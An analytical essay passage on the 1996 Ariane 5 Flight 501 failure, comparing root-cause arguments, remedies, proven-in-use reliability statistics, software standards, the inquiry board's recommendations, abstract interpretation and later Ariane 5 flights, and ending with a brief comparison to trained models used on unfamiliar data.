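Ladkin (1998) tries to sort out the argument between Jézéquel and Meyer and their critics. He divides a system crudely into requirements, design and hardware, and counts programming as part of design. Everyone agrees that the hardware did not cause the failure. Jézéquel and Meyer also rule out a design error, so they should have concluded that it was a requirements error. Ladkin calls their position "mixed up" because they instead propose annotating individual modules, which is a change to the design.

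He himself accepts that it was a requirements error. Engineers had written the program for Ariane 4, and Ariane 5's requirements omitted the limit on BH, which would have conflicted with the planned flight. The natural remedy is to improve how a project handles requirements, for example by testing the integrated system as well as testing each part against its own specification.

Ladkin still thinks the language was partly to blame. Garlington had argued that it was unfair to blame Ada, because Ada offered a way to protect the conversion and the team chose not to use it. Ladkin replies that this argument would excuse almost any language, since a programmer can write the same protection even in raw machine code. He thinks a language should be judged by whether it makes a dangerous omission easy to see. He would require programmers to write an explicit "No Handler" wherever they leave an error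 unhandled. The people who examine a system's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe, could then find those places.

This modest proposal suits Flight 501 well. A marker on the BH conversion might have prompted someone to ask why the guard was missing, and the list of markers might have been short. Ladkin admits that inspectors might skim over a marker. They would also have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to see that the reason no longer held.

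Ted Velkoff, a programmer whose comments Jézéquel also collected, gives some practical support for building contracts into a language. He once added them by hand to about 4,000 lines each of Ada and C++. It worked well, but he had to keep the comments and the checks consistent himself, whereas Eiffel did much of this work for him. This is one person's experience on a small job, and he calls his guess that most of a large team would not bother with the manual work "pure conjecture".

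Ladkin criticizes Baber more strongly for calling inattention to the precondition the "direct cause" of the loss. Accident investigators normally use that term for the last step before the harm, which here was the faulty steering calculation. Ladkin also notes that the engineers had considered range guards and gave a reason for rejecting one for BH. This is a good answer to the claim that they forgot to check the range, but a weaker one to Baber's complaint that nobody traced the limit back to its source.

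### Le Lann's "Ariane 4.5"

In his 1996 analysis, Le Lann rejects the idea that the failure was a software error. He asks readers to imagine that engineers had built the conversion into a chip for speed, with the same 16-bit result. Flight 501 would have failed in the same way, and the board would have had to call it a hardware design error. He compares the board to skin specialists who prescribe creams for blisters caused by repeated food poisoning.

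That analysis lists ten faults in all, three in capturing the requirements, five in the system's design and two in its dimensioning, which means choosing sizes and quantities such as the space for BH. In a later article, Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, reduces the ten to one. His argument goes like this:

- If someone had stopped the alignment function at lift-off, the failure could not have happened.
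- To know that this was the right thing to do, that person had to know that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off.
- Only an Ariane 5 engineer could know that, because it depended on the technology chosen for the rocket.
- It makes no difference whether the function was software or hardware, new or reused, correct or faulty.
- The cause was therefore a failure to capture a requirement, which is a fault of system engineering.

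Nobody meant to build a rocket that used Ariane 5's technology but needed alignment after lift-off. Le Lann calls this imaginary rocket Ariane 4.5 and says that Flight 501 was its only flight. On the next two Ariane 5 flights, 502 and 503, the alignment function was switched off after lift-off. Le Lann therefore argues that bug fixes in the alignment code cannot explain why the failure did not recur.

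His remedy is proof-based system engineering. Engineers turn the customer's needs into an exact statement of the problem, design a solution and prove that it is correct, and only then hand the separate modules to programmers or electronics engineers. The method would have forced someone to state how large horizontal velocity could become on Ariane 5. He reports that his group had applied its version to modular avionics, aircraft landing systems and safety systems for nuclear power plants, but he gives no figures on whether it reduced failures. Nuseibeh considers formal verification of an entire software system like Ariane's typically unfeasible. (Jézéquel and Meyer offered no comparative data for their method either, as Garlington complains.)

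The chip example shows convincingly that "software error" describes where the mistake ended up, not why engineers made it. Ladkin also came to find Le Lann's case "compelling". On his web page *The Ariane 5 Failure*, he writes that Karsten Loer's causal graph of the accident, drawn from the board's report, supports it.

Two steps in the later argument are much weaker. Le Lann says that Ariane 4 needed alignment after lift-off, but Lions makes clear that the function served no purpose on either rocket by then. An Ariane 4 engineer who understood alignment could therefore have seen that it should stop at lift-off, so Ariane 5's engineers were not the only ones who could have known this.

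Le Lann's claim that there was a single cause is also weak, because a causal graph can have several roots. He reasons that the requirements fault must be the root of the whole graph because no other causal factor comes before it. But the decision to leave BH unguarded dates from the design of software that Ariane 4 also used, and no oversight about Ariane 5 caused it. The rule that an exception must stop the processor came from a habit of planning only for hardware failures. Neither resulted from the requirements fault, and the rocket would have survived if either had been absent.

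He concedes that a good software method might, "with luck", have led someone to ask when the function should run and how large horizontal velocity could get. But he objects that a project should not depend on programmers to ask questions whose answers the rocket's engineers already know. This is a reasonable case for giving system engineers the main responsibility, though it does not show that the other faults had no part in the accident.

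### Six remedies compared

Anyone who knows what went wrong can name a change that would have saved the flight. Meyer makes this point himself, and defends contracts as a general habit rather than a fix devised for Ariane. By the same standard, a remedy should also work against faults that nobody has anticipated.

Suppose the SRI had contained a second hidden assumption, so that its attitude calculation was accurate only up to a rate of turn that Ariane 4 never reached but Ariane 5 exceeded on a normal flight. Above that rate, it would have given wrong angles without raising an exception. The table compares how six remedies would have done against the real fault and the invented one.

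| Remedy | Would it have saved Flight 501? | Would it have caught the invented fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard BH | Almost certainly | No |
| Stop alignment at lift-off | Yes | No, because the rocket needs the attitude calculation in flight |
| State a precondition | Only if someone compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory | Only if engineers had noticed the limit on turning and written that down too |
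| Put the trajectory in the specification | Probably, if the supplier then tested or analysed the SRI against it | Probably, on the same condition |
| Test the real SRI on a simulated flight | Almost certainly | Yes, if the simulated rocket turned as fast as the real one |
| Keep sending data after an exception | Probably, because the attitude calculation was still sound | No, because the SRI would already be sending wrong angles |

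Guarding BH and stopping alignment would have been the two surest ways to save Flight 501, and they are the easiest to think of afterwards, but neither protects against the invented fault. The board's recommendation R1 extends the second fix to every function the rocket does not need in flight. This protects against any fault in those functions, but not against faults in the functions the rocket does need.

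Testing the real SRI works best overall because nobody has to suspect a particular variable first. But tests cover only the flights that engineers simulate. If BH had overflowed only in a rare wind, a hundred normal simulations might have missed it, whereas a precondition declaring the limit on BH would cover every possible value. Tests and preconditions are therefore useful for different faults, and a project that has the resources for both should use them.

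Most of these remedies would miss some hidden assumptions. Meyer says that many of his observations also apply to NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 after a mix-up between English and metric units. In the same newsgroup discussion, Gisle Sælensminde doubts that the developers would have thought to write the unit into a contract. A range check might not have helped either, since a number in the wrong unit can still lie within the permitted range.

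### What it means to choose a root cause

Several of these diagnoses can be true together because the accident needed several conditions at once. The loss of guidance required all five of the following:

- The alignment function was still running about 30 seconds after lift-off.
- BH had grown too large for a 16-bit integer.
- The conversion had no guard.
- An exception stopped the processor.
- The backup had the same fault.

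This failure required all five conditions to be true, so changing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Dewar describes such disasters as a chain of occurrences in which fixing any one would have avoided the problem. According to Ladkin, the US Air Force defines a cause as any condition whose removal would have prevented the accident.

The missing tests and reviews are slightly different from the five conditions. A test would have given engineers a reason to change one of the conditions before the flight, but it would not have changed any of them by itself. The same is true of a written precondition or a trajectory in the specification.

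This is also why Jézéquel and Meyer's method of elimination fails. Ruling out possible causes one by one identifies the cause only if there is just one. Nor can the blame be divided into percentages, because each of the five conditions was necessary, just as a rectangle needs both width and height to have any area.

But defining a root cause as any necessary condition is too broad. It would include Ariane 5's faster climb, which was as necessary to the accident as the missing guard but which nobody proposes to change. Singling out one condition as the root cause requires another standard. Le Lann looks for the earliest mistake in the chain, Meyer for a habit that would prevent many similar mistakes with little effort, and Leveson for factors that recur across accidents, such as complacency about software and unclear responsibility. These standards are ways to decide what to change next time,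 and the answer can reasonably differ for a rocket programme, a software company and a university course.

The answer also affects whose work has to change. Nuseibeh collected five verdicts on Flight 501, from programmers, designers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers. Each group thought better work in its own field would have prevented the failure, and he considers all five views valid. His colleague Jeff Kramer noticed that the people making these claims were researchers, and that practitioners were much less willing to accept the blame. The same caution applies to the main rivals in this debate, since Meyer's company sold Eiffel and Le Lann's group had developed the method he recommended.

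The board was free to address more than one condition, and its recommendations cover most of the remedies in the table. If the project had carried out one of them badly, the others could still have saved the next rocket.

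## How much does a good flight record prove about reused software?

Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the inertial reference system (SRI) worked on Ariane 4, but they could not show how it would behave on Ariane 5, where the horizontal bias (BH) grew about five times as fast. Even for Ariane 4, the record was too short to prove very high reliability.

Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they argue that it is dependable because of its good service record, and they often rely on this argument when they want to use an existing product in a new setting. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, work out when the argument is valid and use Ariane as one of their two examples. They write that a version of the argument without numbers led the Ariane 5 project to reduce its testing. This fits the project's 1992 decision to leave the SRIs out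 of the system simulations, partly on the grounds that the SRIs were already qualified.

### How a program can have a failure rate

A program does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs from the same starting state. It is therefore not obvious what it would mean for a program to fail once in every thousand hours. Schäbe and Braband's answer is that the randomness comes from outside. They treat the program as a fixed function F that turns its whole history of inputs into an output:

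Aₙ = F(Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, E₁)

Here Aₙ is the latest output, Eₙ the latest input and E₁ the first. Earlier inputs matter because the program stores values as it runs. Every input history leads to either a correct or an incorrect output, and Schäbe and Braband call the set of histories that lead to incorrect outputs N. In a good program N is very small, and it stays the same until someone changes the program. The program fails when the outside world supplies a history in N.

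How often a software fault causes a failure depends on the environment as well as the program. The SRI would fail whenever BH passed 32,767 while the alignment function was running. This never happened on Ariane 4 flights but would have happened on any normal Ariane 5 flight, so moving the software to the new rocket raised the fault's failure rate from zero to practically 100%.

Most large programs contain several faults, each with its own triggers. Schäbe and Braband use a theorem by Grigelionis to show that the combined failures approximate a Poisson process if each fault is rarely triggered, the faults are independent and conditions stay steady. In a Poisson process, events happen at a constant average rate λ, regardless of when the last one occurred. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt), and engineers can use this formula to calculate an upper limit on λ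 from a failure-free record.

### When the formula applies

Schäbe and Braband's conditions for using a service record this way come down to four:

- The inputs vary randomly, are typical of the intended use, and follow the same pattern over time.
- Failures are rare and independent of each other.
- Someone records all the time in service and every failure, and the failures are noticeable enough to record.
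- The component stays the same. Fixing a bug usually makes it a different component.

Their other example, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, shows how the pattern of inputs can change even if nobody alters the machine. It gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One fault appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. The danger would have grown as they became more skilled, so a clean record from their first months on the machine would have been misleading. (Another fault was an overflow. The software kept adding one to a safety flag, which occasionally went back to zero and made the machine skip its checks.)

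Ariane 4's clean record could also have hidden wrong results from the alignment function. Nothing used BH after lift-off, so the record showed only that the function had not stopped the SRI.

The component had probably changed too. O'Halloran described a switch to laser gyroscopes and new software. Under Schäbe and Braband's rule, this made the SRI a different component, so flights with the older unit should not count.

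### What 116 flights can show

Ariane 4 flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003. Three of those flights failed, but Schäbe and Braband assume that the SRI worked without error on all 116 and that a mission lasted one hour on average. This gives 116 hours of service.

They compare records like this with the scale in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The scale runs from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. In the Therac-25 example, they say that a SIL 1 claim requires 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure. They do not derive the number, but it matches the SIL 1 limit for continuously operating systems, which is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. A system that failed exactly that often would have a

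e^(−300,000 ÷ 100,000) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

chance of getting through 300,000 hours without a failure. A clean record of that length therefore shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. Ariane 4's 116 hours are about one 2,600th of the requirement.

The higher levels are even harder to prove through service alone. Schäbe and Braband report that the European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation, among other evidence, for SIL 3 and 4. By the same calculation, a million hours without failure only show that the rate is below about three failures per million hours. SIL 3 allows no more than one failure per ten million hours, so the recommended record is about 30 times too short to prove SIL 3 on its own.

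For a rocket, the chance of failure per flight is a more natural measure than a rate per hour. If this chance is p, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% for 116 flights gives

(1 − p)^116 = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.55%.

A record of 116 flights without an SRI failure is consistent with a failure chance of up to about one flight in 39. (A common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of flights, gives 2.6%.) The software may have been much more reliable than that on Ariane 4, but the flights don't prove it. Ariane 5's design reliability of 98.5% allowed the whole rocket to fail on only 1.5% of flights. Even if the two rockets had flown identical trajectories, the 116 flights could not have shown that the SRI alone met that target.

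The project also had far fewer than 116 flights as evidence. About 58 Ariane 4s had flown by 4 June 1996, counting from the rocket's launch numbers. Probably fewer had carried the laser-gyroscope version of the SRI, but neither the board's public report nor Schäbe and Braband give the number. The table includes 20 flights to show how little a shorter record would prove. The last column assumes that the alignment function ran for 40 seconds after each lift-off.

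| Flights without an SRI failure | Highest failure chance per flight, at 95% confidence | Total running time of the alignment function in flight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (for illustration) | 13.9% | 13 minutes |
| 58 (Ariane 4 flights before Flight 501) | 5.0% | 39 minutes |
| 116 (all Ariane 4 flights) | 2.5% | 77 minutes |
| 199 (enough to show 1.5%) | 1.5% | 133 minutes |

The function that failed ran for roughly 40 seconds of each Ariane 4 flight, so it had less than 40 minutes of flight time before Flight 501 and about 1.3 hours over Ariane 4's entire career. Even these totals overstate the evidence, because each flight repeated roughly the same 40 seconds on a similar path.

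### Why a longer record would not have helped

Suppose that a share s of the flights in the new use are just like the old ones, and that the record limits the chance of failure on those flights to p. The record sets no limit for the remaining flights, which might all fail. The highest overall chance of failure that the record allows is then

s × p + (1 − s).

If 90% of the new flights are like the old ones and p is 2.5%, the limit is about 12%. A million clean flights would bring p close to zero, but the limit would still be 10%, because none of those flights tested the unfamiliar conditions.

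For the alignment function on Ariane 5, s was zero because every normal flight would have taken BH well beyond the values it reached on Ariane 4. The limit was therefore 100%, however long the record was. Schäbe and Braband also conclude that the change of environment would have invalidated any argument from operational experience. They add that the project would have had to show that Ariane 5 was similar enough to Ariane 4 as a system.

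Ariane 4's flight record was still relevant to some of the SRI's work. Before launch, both rockets stood still on a pad at Kourou, under the same gravity and Earth rotation, so Ariane 4's countdowns were reasonable evidence that the SRI would align properly on an Ariane 5 pad. A project relying on a service record should check, for each function, whether the inputs will stay the same.

Counting successes and failures also leaves out how close each flight came to the limit. A flight on which BH reached 95% of the limit would have counted as a success, just like one on which it reached 30%. On the rough estimates given earlier, BH on Ariane 4 had reached 27% to 36% of the limit when the alignment function stopped. If engineers had measured this on one flight and multiplied it by five for Ariane 5's faster build-up of horizontal velocity, they would have got 133% to 178% of the limit. They would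 have needed both rockets' trajectories to know the factor was five, but not a long flight record.

### The case for leaving working code alone

There were good reasons for the partners' presumed reluctance to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Any edit can introduce a fault, and the edited version has no service record. Under Schäbe and Braband's rule, a bug fix usually creates a different component, so a project that changes one line can no longer rely on the old flights without further argument.

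Aviation rules also favour unchanged code. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows the original approval to cover unmodified software in a new system. The software's usage history must be acceptable, and its original development must have been strict enough for its new role. A manufacturer that modifies the software must analyse the effects of the change and repeat any verification the analysis shows is necessary.

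Whether to change the code depends on two risks. Let q be the chance that the old code causes the loss of the rocket in its new use, and r the chance that a change introduces a fault that testing misses and that causes the loss of the rocket. Leaving the code alone is safer when q is smaller than r. With invented figures of 0.01% for q and 0.1% for r, changing the code would make the loss of the rocket ten times as likely.

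On Flight 501, q was practically 100%. Ariane 4's flights gave the partners no way to estimate q for a different trajectory. The general preference for stable code was reasonable, but the partners needed evidence from Ariane 5's flight path before applying it to the SRI.

They could also have got that evidence by running the unchanged SRI through a simulated Ariane 5 flight, which would have introduced no new faults and kept the old record valid. The case for leaving code alone is a fair defence of keeping the alignment function, but it does not justify skipping the test.

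### What the standards in force in 2026 require

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition revises the annex on "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples. Schäbe and Braband had already described the annex as controversial and under revision in 2015. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists new requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works.

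DO-178C, the current standard for aircraft software, was published in 2011 and accepts service history as an alternative way to show that software is fit for use. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the differences from the previous edition, explains that applicants must show that the old usage and environment are relevant, and must account for changes to the software and any code that was inactive during the period. They count flight hours for software that runs continuously and the number of uses for software that runs on demand, such as landing-gear software. DO-178C sets no minimum amount, but an applicant who wants more credit for the record needs a longer one.

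This relevance test would have made it very hard to use Ariane 4's record for Ariane 5. The simpler route for unmodified software might have been easier. Manufacturers taking that route look for safety problems in earlier installations, and BH had never caused one.

Another addition to DO-178C is more relevant to the fault on Flight 501. An FAA summary of the changes lists "any limitations of use" among the information that software developers should give the engineers responsible for the whole system. The inquiry board wanted suppliers to declare similar restrictions, which for the SRI would have included the 16-bit limit on BH.

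NASA does not let a good record replace testing. Under its current software requirements, NPR 7150.2D (effective March 2022 to March 2027), projects must verify and validate a reused component to the same level as a similar newly developed one "for its intended use". A project can get permission to depart from a requirement like this, but it must record the risk and its reasons for departing. The Ariane code contained no such explanation for the three unguarded variables.

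But the same level of testing would not necessarily have saved Flight 501. The SRI's specification omitted Ariane 5's trajectory, so a team that developed a new unit and tested it only against that specification could also have missed the problem. NASA's rule works only if someone describes the intended use fully enough to test it.

ECSS-Q-ST-80C, the European space standard for software quality, has the most detailed reuse rules of the four. Its current revision dates from 30 April 2025 and comes from ECSS, the body that writes common standards for European space projects. The standard requires a project to check existing software against the project's own functional, performance and quality requirements (ECSS, 2025). The project must also examine the software's design documents, test coverage and any remaining defects or waivers. Engineers must reconstruct any missing documents or tests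 from the software itself.

A project can use service history only when the original development data are unavailable and cannot be fully reconstructed. Even then, it must write and run tests based on the user documentation and show that the history is relevant to the new operational environment. It must also report error rates, the effects of modifications and how well earlier users recorded problems.

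ECSS requires the project to record all this in a software reuse file, along with the assumptions behind its estimate of how much it can reuse. The customer must accept the file's description of the exact version being reused, and the project updates the file at milestones as it corrects shortcomings. A similar file for the SRI would have been a natural place to record that BH was safe only because Ariane 4 gained horizontal speed slowly.

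## What was changed afterwards, and did it work?

ESA and CNES accepted all 14 of the inquiry board's recommendations, and none of Ariane 5's 116 later flights failed because of a fault in the SRI software. The simplest change, switching off the alignment function at lift-off, had the clearest result. There is less evidence about whether the other changes worked. In 2018 another Ariane 5 went off course because engineers had given its inertial units a wrong value.

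### The 14 recommendations

The table groups the recommendations by purpose. The last column gives the position in December 1996, mostly as de Dalmau and Gigou describe it.

| Purpose | What the board asked for | What the project reported |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unneeded functions | R1: switch off alignment right after lift-off, and run nothing in flight that the rocket does not need | Engineers had removed all such functions from the SRI |
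| Test the complete system | R2: run closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible, and a complete simulation before every mission. R10: put trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. R11: review and extend test coverage | The test facility could take a real SRI processor, and ESA had promised to run real trajectories on the SRI's electronics |
| Expose hidden assumptions | R4: review the software in each piece of equipment and declare all restrictions on use. R5: review all flight software and check the range of every variable. R12: treat justification documents as carefully as code | An analysis of the software at system level had found no fundamental problem |
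| Contain software failures | R3: keep sensors sending best-effort data. R6: confine exceptions to tasks. R8: reconsider which components are critical | Exceptions would no longer shut down the SRI's processor |
| Clarify responsibility and bring in outsiders | R9: include outside reviewers. R13: set up a team to write strict rules for qualifying software. R14: give the partners clear authority and simple interfaces | One contractor had taken charge of software across the rocket, and outside experts had joined the reviews |
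| Preserve evidence | R7: transmit more data when a component fails | Engineers had modified the telemetry system |

R1 has the best evidence of having been carried out. Engineers had coded the change and tested it on single units by the end of 1996, and Le Lann, a critic of the official account, confirms that the next two flights used it.

The project also made changes beyond correcting the fault that had destroyed Flight 501. In the SRI, engineers masked underflows, which are results too close to zero for the computer's number format. Treating such a result as zero is usually harmless, but under the old rule any exception it raised would have stopped the processor. They also decided that the backup OBC would keep its processor running after an anomaly. The OBC change suggests that Lions was right to suspect that the habit of treating software as correct until it failed extended beyond the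 SRI.

Another change moved the latest point for an automatic hold in the countdown from H0 − 3 s to H0 + 7 s, so the launch could stop if equipment failed while the Vulcain was starting up. The solid boosters ignite half a second after that limit and can't be switched off.

In response to R14, the Industrial Architect also became "software architect", responsible for approving the specification and qualification plan for software inside each piece of equipment and working out how that software affected the rest of the rocket. This directly addressed the gap between the SRI's supplier and the people who knew the trajectory. That September, ESA announced that CNES and the Industrial Architect had also formed a joint team under three senior managers. ESA and CNES had already decided on specialised audits by 10 June, before the board first met, according to ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5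 test flight* (1996).

R8, R10 and R13 are harder to confirm. The project reviewed how the rocket would cope if both copies of a unit failed, which covers part of R8. It also planned new rules for qualifying software, which covers part of R13. For R10, it aimed to tell equipment suppliers about both normal and degraded trajectories, but de Dalmau and Gigou do not mention a rewritten SRI specification.

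Almost all of this evidence comes from the organisations that the board had criticised. Le Lann tried to find out whether the software reviews had uncovered other errors that could have destroyed Flight 502. The only substantive reply was that experts had found errors, but none that were fatal. That fits the project's own account, but outsiders could not check it.

The delays to the next launch suggest that the corrective work was real and larger than expected. In September 1996 ESA was aiming for mid-April 1997. By December the target was 8 July, and in March it moved to mid-September because of further work on safety margins and degraded modes, according to ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997). Ariane 502 flew on 30 October.

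### Calculating every value a variable can take

Recommendation R5 was for the project to check the range of every variable in the flight software. Abstract interpretation can do this automatically. It works through the program with ranges in place of numbers, whereas a test runs the program on one set of inputs at a time. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10 and y between 5 and 20, then x + y lies between 5 and 30. If the calculated range fits in the variable's storage space, no combination of those inputs can cause an overflow.

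Loops make this harder. *History of Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2021) describes an early example from 1975 by Patrick and Radhia Cousot, the French computer scientists who developed the method. A variable j starts at 1, and the program adds 1 while j is at most 10. Once the upper limit rises from 1 to 2, the analyser treats it as unbounded instead of following every step, which might never end in another program. It then calculates that j is at least 11 when the loop ends, with no upper limit. This answer is safe because it includes the true value, 11, but an overflow check based on it would raise a false alarm.

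This kind of analysis found the origin of the Flight 501 failure after the event, as Cousot and Cousot report in *Verification of Embedded Software*. The tool was probably IABC, which INRIA developed around 1993. Engineers scaled it up for Ariane 5's Ada programs, and Polyspace Technologies then turned it into a commercial product, according to Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues in *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation*.

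Cousot and Cousot don't give the length of the program or the number of other alarms. The number matters because engineers who would look closely at one of five alarms may dismiss one of five hundred. An alarm on BH also wouldn't have been news to the SRI's designers, because their own analysis had already listed BH among seven variables that could overflow. They needed a reliable figure for how large BH could get.

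### Trying the method on BH

The rough linear estimate of BH used earlier shows where that figure has to come from. If BH rose steadily on Ariane 5 and reached 32,767 after 30 seconds of flight, it grew by about 1,092 a second. On Ariane 4 it grew a fifth as fast, or about 218 a second. The alignment function ran for up to 40 seconds after lift-off on both rockets. Multiplying the range of growth rates by the range of times gives the range of BH:

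- Ariane 4: [0, 218] × [0, 40] ≈ [0, 8,700]. This fits into 16 bits, so the conversion passes.
- Ariane 5: [0, 1,092] × [0, 40] ≈ [0, 43,700]. The top of the range is above 32,767, so the analyser raises an alarm.
- No growth rate specified: BH could be anything, so the analyser raises an alarm here too.
- Ariane 5 with alignment off at lift-off: [0, 1,092] × [0, 0] = [0, 0]. The conversion passes.

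The conversion is the same in all four cases, and an out-of-date range is more dangerous here than a missing one. If engineers had analysed the Ariane 5 software with Ariane 4's figures, the conversion would have passed, giving them what looked like a mathematical proof that it was safe. With no figures, they would have got an alarm. An analyst working from the SRI's specification, which omitted the trajectory, should have entered no range. The alarm could have saved the rocket if it had led someone to ask for the trajectory, but it might have been dismissed because BH had a large margin on Ariane 4.

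Bouissou and colleagues found the same need in practice in their 2009 study for ESA, which tested newer analysis tools on safety software from the ATV, a European cargo spacecraft. Much of the preparation could be reused, but engineers had to define the acceptable input values afresh for each project. Users could also give the analyser "known facts", which it treated as true. "BH stays far below its limit" is the kind of statement an engineer might have entered.

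### How useful the tools became

By the time of that study, the aerospace company Astrium was using Polyspace's tool on all its critical launcher and spacecraft software. *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability*, a customer story from MathWorks, which now sells the tool, gives a figure of 100,000 lines of Ada for launch vehicles. It also reports that the company checked its subcontractors' code as well as its own, which would have covered a unit like the SRI.

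The tool raised so many false alarms that engineers had to turn off its analysis of floating-point overflows, and the ATV team gave up on it for its safety software. Bouissou and colleagues do not specify whether the disabled checks included conversions from floating-point numbers to integers, like the conversion of BH that failed on Flight 501.

The newer ASTRÉE did much better. It analysed 8,000 lines of control code in two and a half minutes on a laptop, and 6,000 lines of navigation code in under two minutes. It found several real bugs, including a faulty numerical guard. After engineers added some guards and known facts, it produced no false alarms. It also proved that many guards were unnecessary, which could have helped the SRI's designers save processor time. But ASTRÉE analysed C programs and could not analyse Ada.

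An analyser that looks for overflows would not flag a rule that shuts down a processor, or an OBC that reads an error report as an angle. Proving that a program meets its full specification checks more, but takes much more work. Cousot and Cousot describe the software for the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, for which engineers had to handle 27,800 proof steps by hand. The whole project was rumoured to have taken 600 person-years. Nobody had reported an error in that software by 2001, but the proof did not cover the central control software it exchanged data with. A proof of the SRI's software alone would have had a similar gap if the specification still omitted Ariane 5's trajectory.

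### Flights 502 and 503

Flight 502 lifted off on 30 October 1997 and safely passed the point at which Flight 501 had failed. This was strong evidence that R1 worked, because the unchanged software would have failed on almost any normal Ariane 5 flight. The flight gave no evidence about whether R3 or R6 worked, because those changes take effect only when an exception is raised, and the function that had raised the exception on Flight 501 was now off.

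Le Lann calls the flight successful, while launch records usually list it as a partial failure. FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit* reported that the main engine shut down slightly early and left the payload in too low an orbit, which would not have been a full success for a customer with a satellite on board. Le Lann was writing about the alignment function, and the flight did succeed in that respect.

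The cause was unrelated to the SRI. During the main stage's flight, something twisted the rocket about its long axis with a torque of 900 newton metres, about what a 90 kg person exerts hanging from a one-metre lever. Engineers suspected either a rough inner surface in the Vulcain's nozzle, which would make part of the exhaust spiral, or a broken rod on the turbine exhaust pipes. Three test firings on the ground produced very similar torques, which confirmed the first explanation. ESA's *Ariane-502* (1998) concludes that the twisting also caused the early shutdown. Engineers moved the turbine exhausts to counter the torque and gave Flight 503 an extra attitude control unit as a precaution.

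Flight 503 succeeded in October 1998 and completed the rocket's qualification. The replacement Cluster II satellites instead flew in pairs on Russian Soyuz rockets in July and August 2000, and they collected data for more than two decades.

### The final record

Ariane 5 flew for the last time in July 2023. It had made 117 launches, with two failures and three partial failures.

| Launch | Date | Outcome | Cause |
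|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (Flight 501) | June 1996 | Failure | Overflow that shut down both SRIs |
| 2nd (Flight 502) | October 1997 | Partial failure | Twisting from the main engine's exhaust |
| 10th | July 2001 | Partial failure | Unstable combustion as the upper stage ignited |
| 14th | December 2002 | Failure | Damage to the nozzle of a new version of the main engine |
| 97th (Flight VA241) | January 2018 | Partial failure | Wrong value in the inertial units' alignment data |

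Ariane 5 failed twice in 117 launches, a rate of 1.7%, very close to the 1.5% its design reliability allowed. Including the three partial failures, the rate was 4.3%. Four of the five problems came in the first 14 launches, and the next 82 launches all succeeded.

The flight record gives only limited support for the software changes. Ariane 5 flew 116 times after Flight 501, which happens to match Ariane 4's total, so the same calculation applies. SRI software caused no failures in those 116 flights, but the chance of one could still have been as high as 2.5% per flight. That figure assumes the software stayed the same for 26 years. The flight record also can't show how much of any improvement came from better reviews and how much from better tests, or how many faults either caught on the ground.

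### Flight VA241

On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 carried two communications satellites, SES-14 and Al Yah 3, towards an unusually high transfer orbit. Before launch, engineers must give the inertial units an azimuth, a compass direction measured in degrees from north. The value for an ordinary transfer orbit was 90 degrees. This mission needed 70, but the value stayed at 90, and the standard checks did not detect the error.

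The rocket correctly followed wrong navigation data, so it flew in the wrong direction. A second inertial unit could not help because it had the same wrong value.

The size of the error fits this explanation. An orbit's inclination is its tilt from the equator. Ignoring the Earth's rotation and any later steering, a rocket that leaves latitude φ on a course θ degrees away from due east enters an orbit with an inclination i, where

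cos i = cos φ × cos θ.

Kourou's launch pad is about 5.2 degrees north of the equator. With a course 20 degrees away from east, this gives

cos i = 0.996 × 0.940 ≈ 0.936, so i ≈ 20.6 degrees.

The planned orbital inclination was 3 degrees, but the satellites ended up almost 18 degrees off. Both reached their final orbits with their own engines, but Al Yah 3 used so much propellant that its working life fell to about nine years. The rocket had also passed close to the town of Kourou. By the time the safety officer wanted to destroy it, falling debris might have been more dangerous than letting it continue.

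No remedy aimed at the overflow would have caught this error. Both 70 and 90 are valid azimuths, so either would pass a range check, an analyser set to accept any direction, or a precondition that only required a number from 0 to 360. The complete simulation before every mission that the board had asked for in R2 could have revealed the error, but only if it used the value actually loaded into the inertial units. A simulation that took the correct azimuth from the mission plan would have reached the right orbit even though the rocket itself held the wrong value.

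French newspapers reported that the launch team had stopped double-checking guidance parameters to avoid duplicating work. Arianespace and the manufacturer, ArianeGroup, insisted that their control processes had not changed. If the companies were right, the weakness may have been there for years. A missing check on the azimuth does no harm on missions that use the standard value, so their success would not have exposed it.

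The direct remedy is to compare the azimuth in the inertial units with the one in the mission's specification, which takes a single subtraction, but this works only if the specification is right. If someone had copied the usual 90 degrees into both, the two values would have matched. It would be safer to have a second person calculate the azimuth from the orbit the customer ordered, then compare the result with the value loaded on the rocket.

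## How does the failure compare with a trained model used on unfamiliar data?

Like the software on Flight 501, a trained model can fail because people test it under one set of conditions and use it under another, but it usually fails in a different way. The SRI had one numerical limit that an engineer could have worked out beforehand, and it stopped when BH crossed that limit. A trained model usually has no written limit, and its wrong answers can look just like its right ones.

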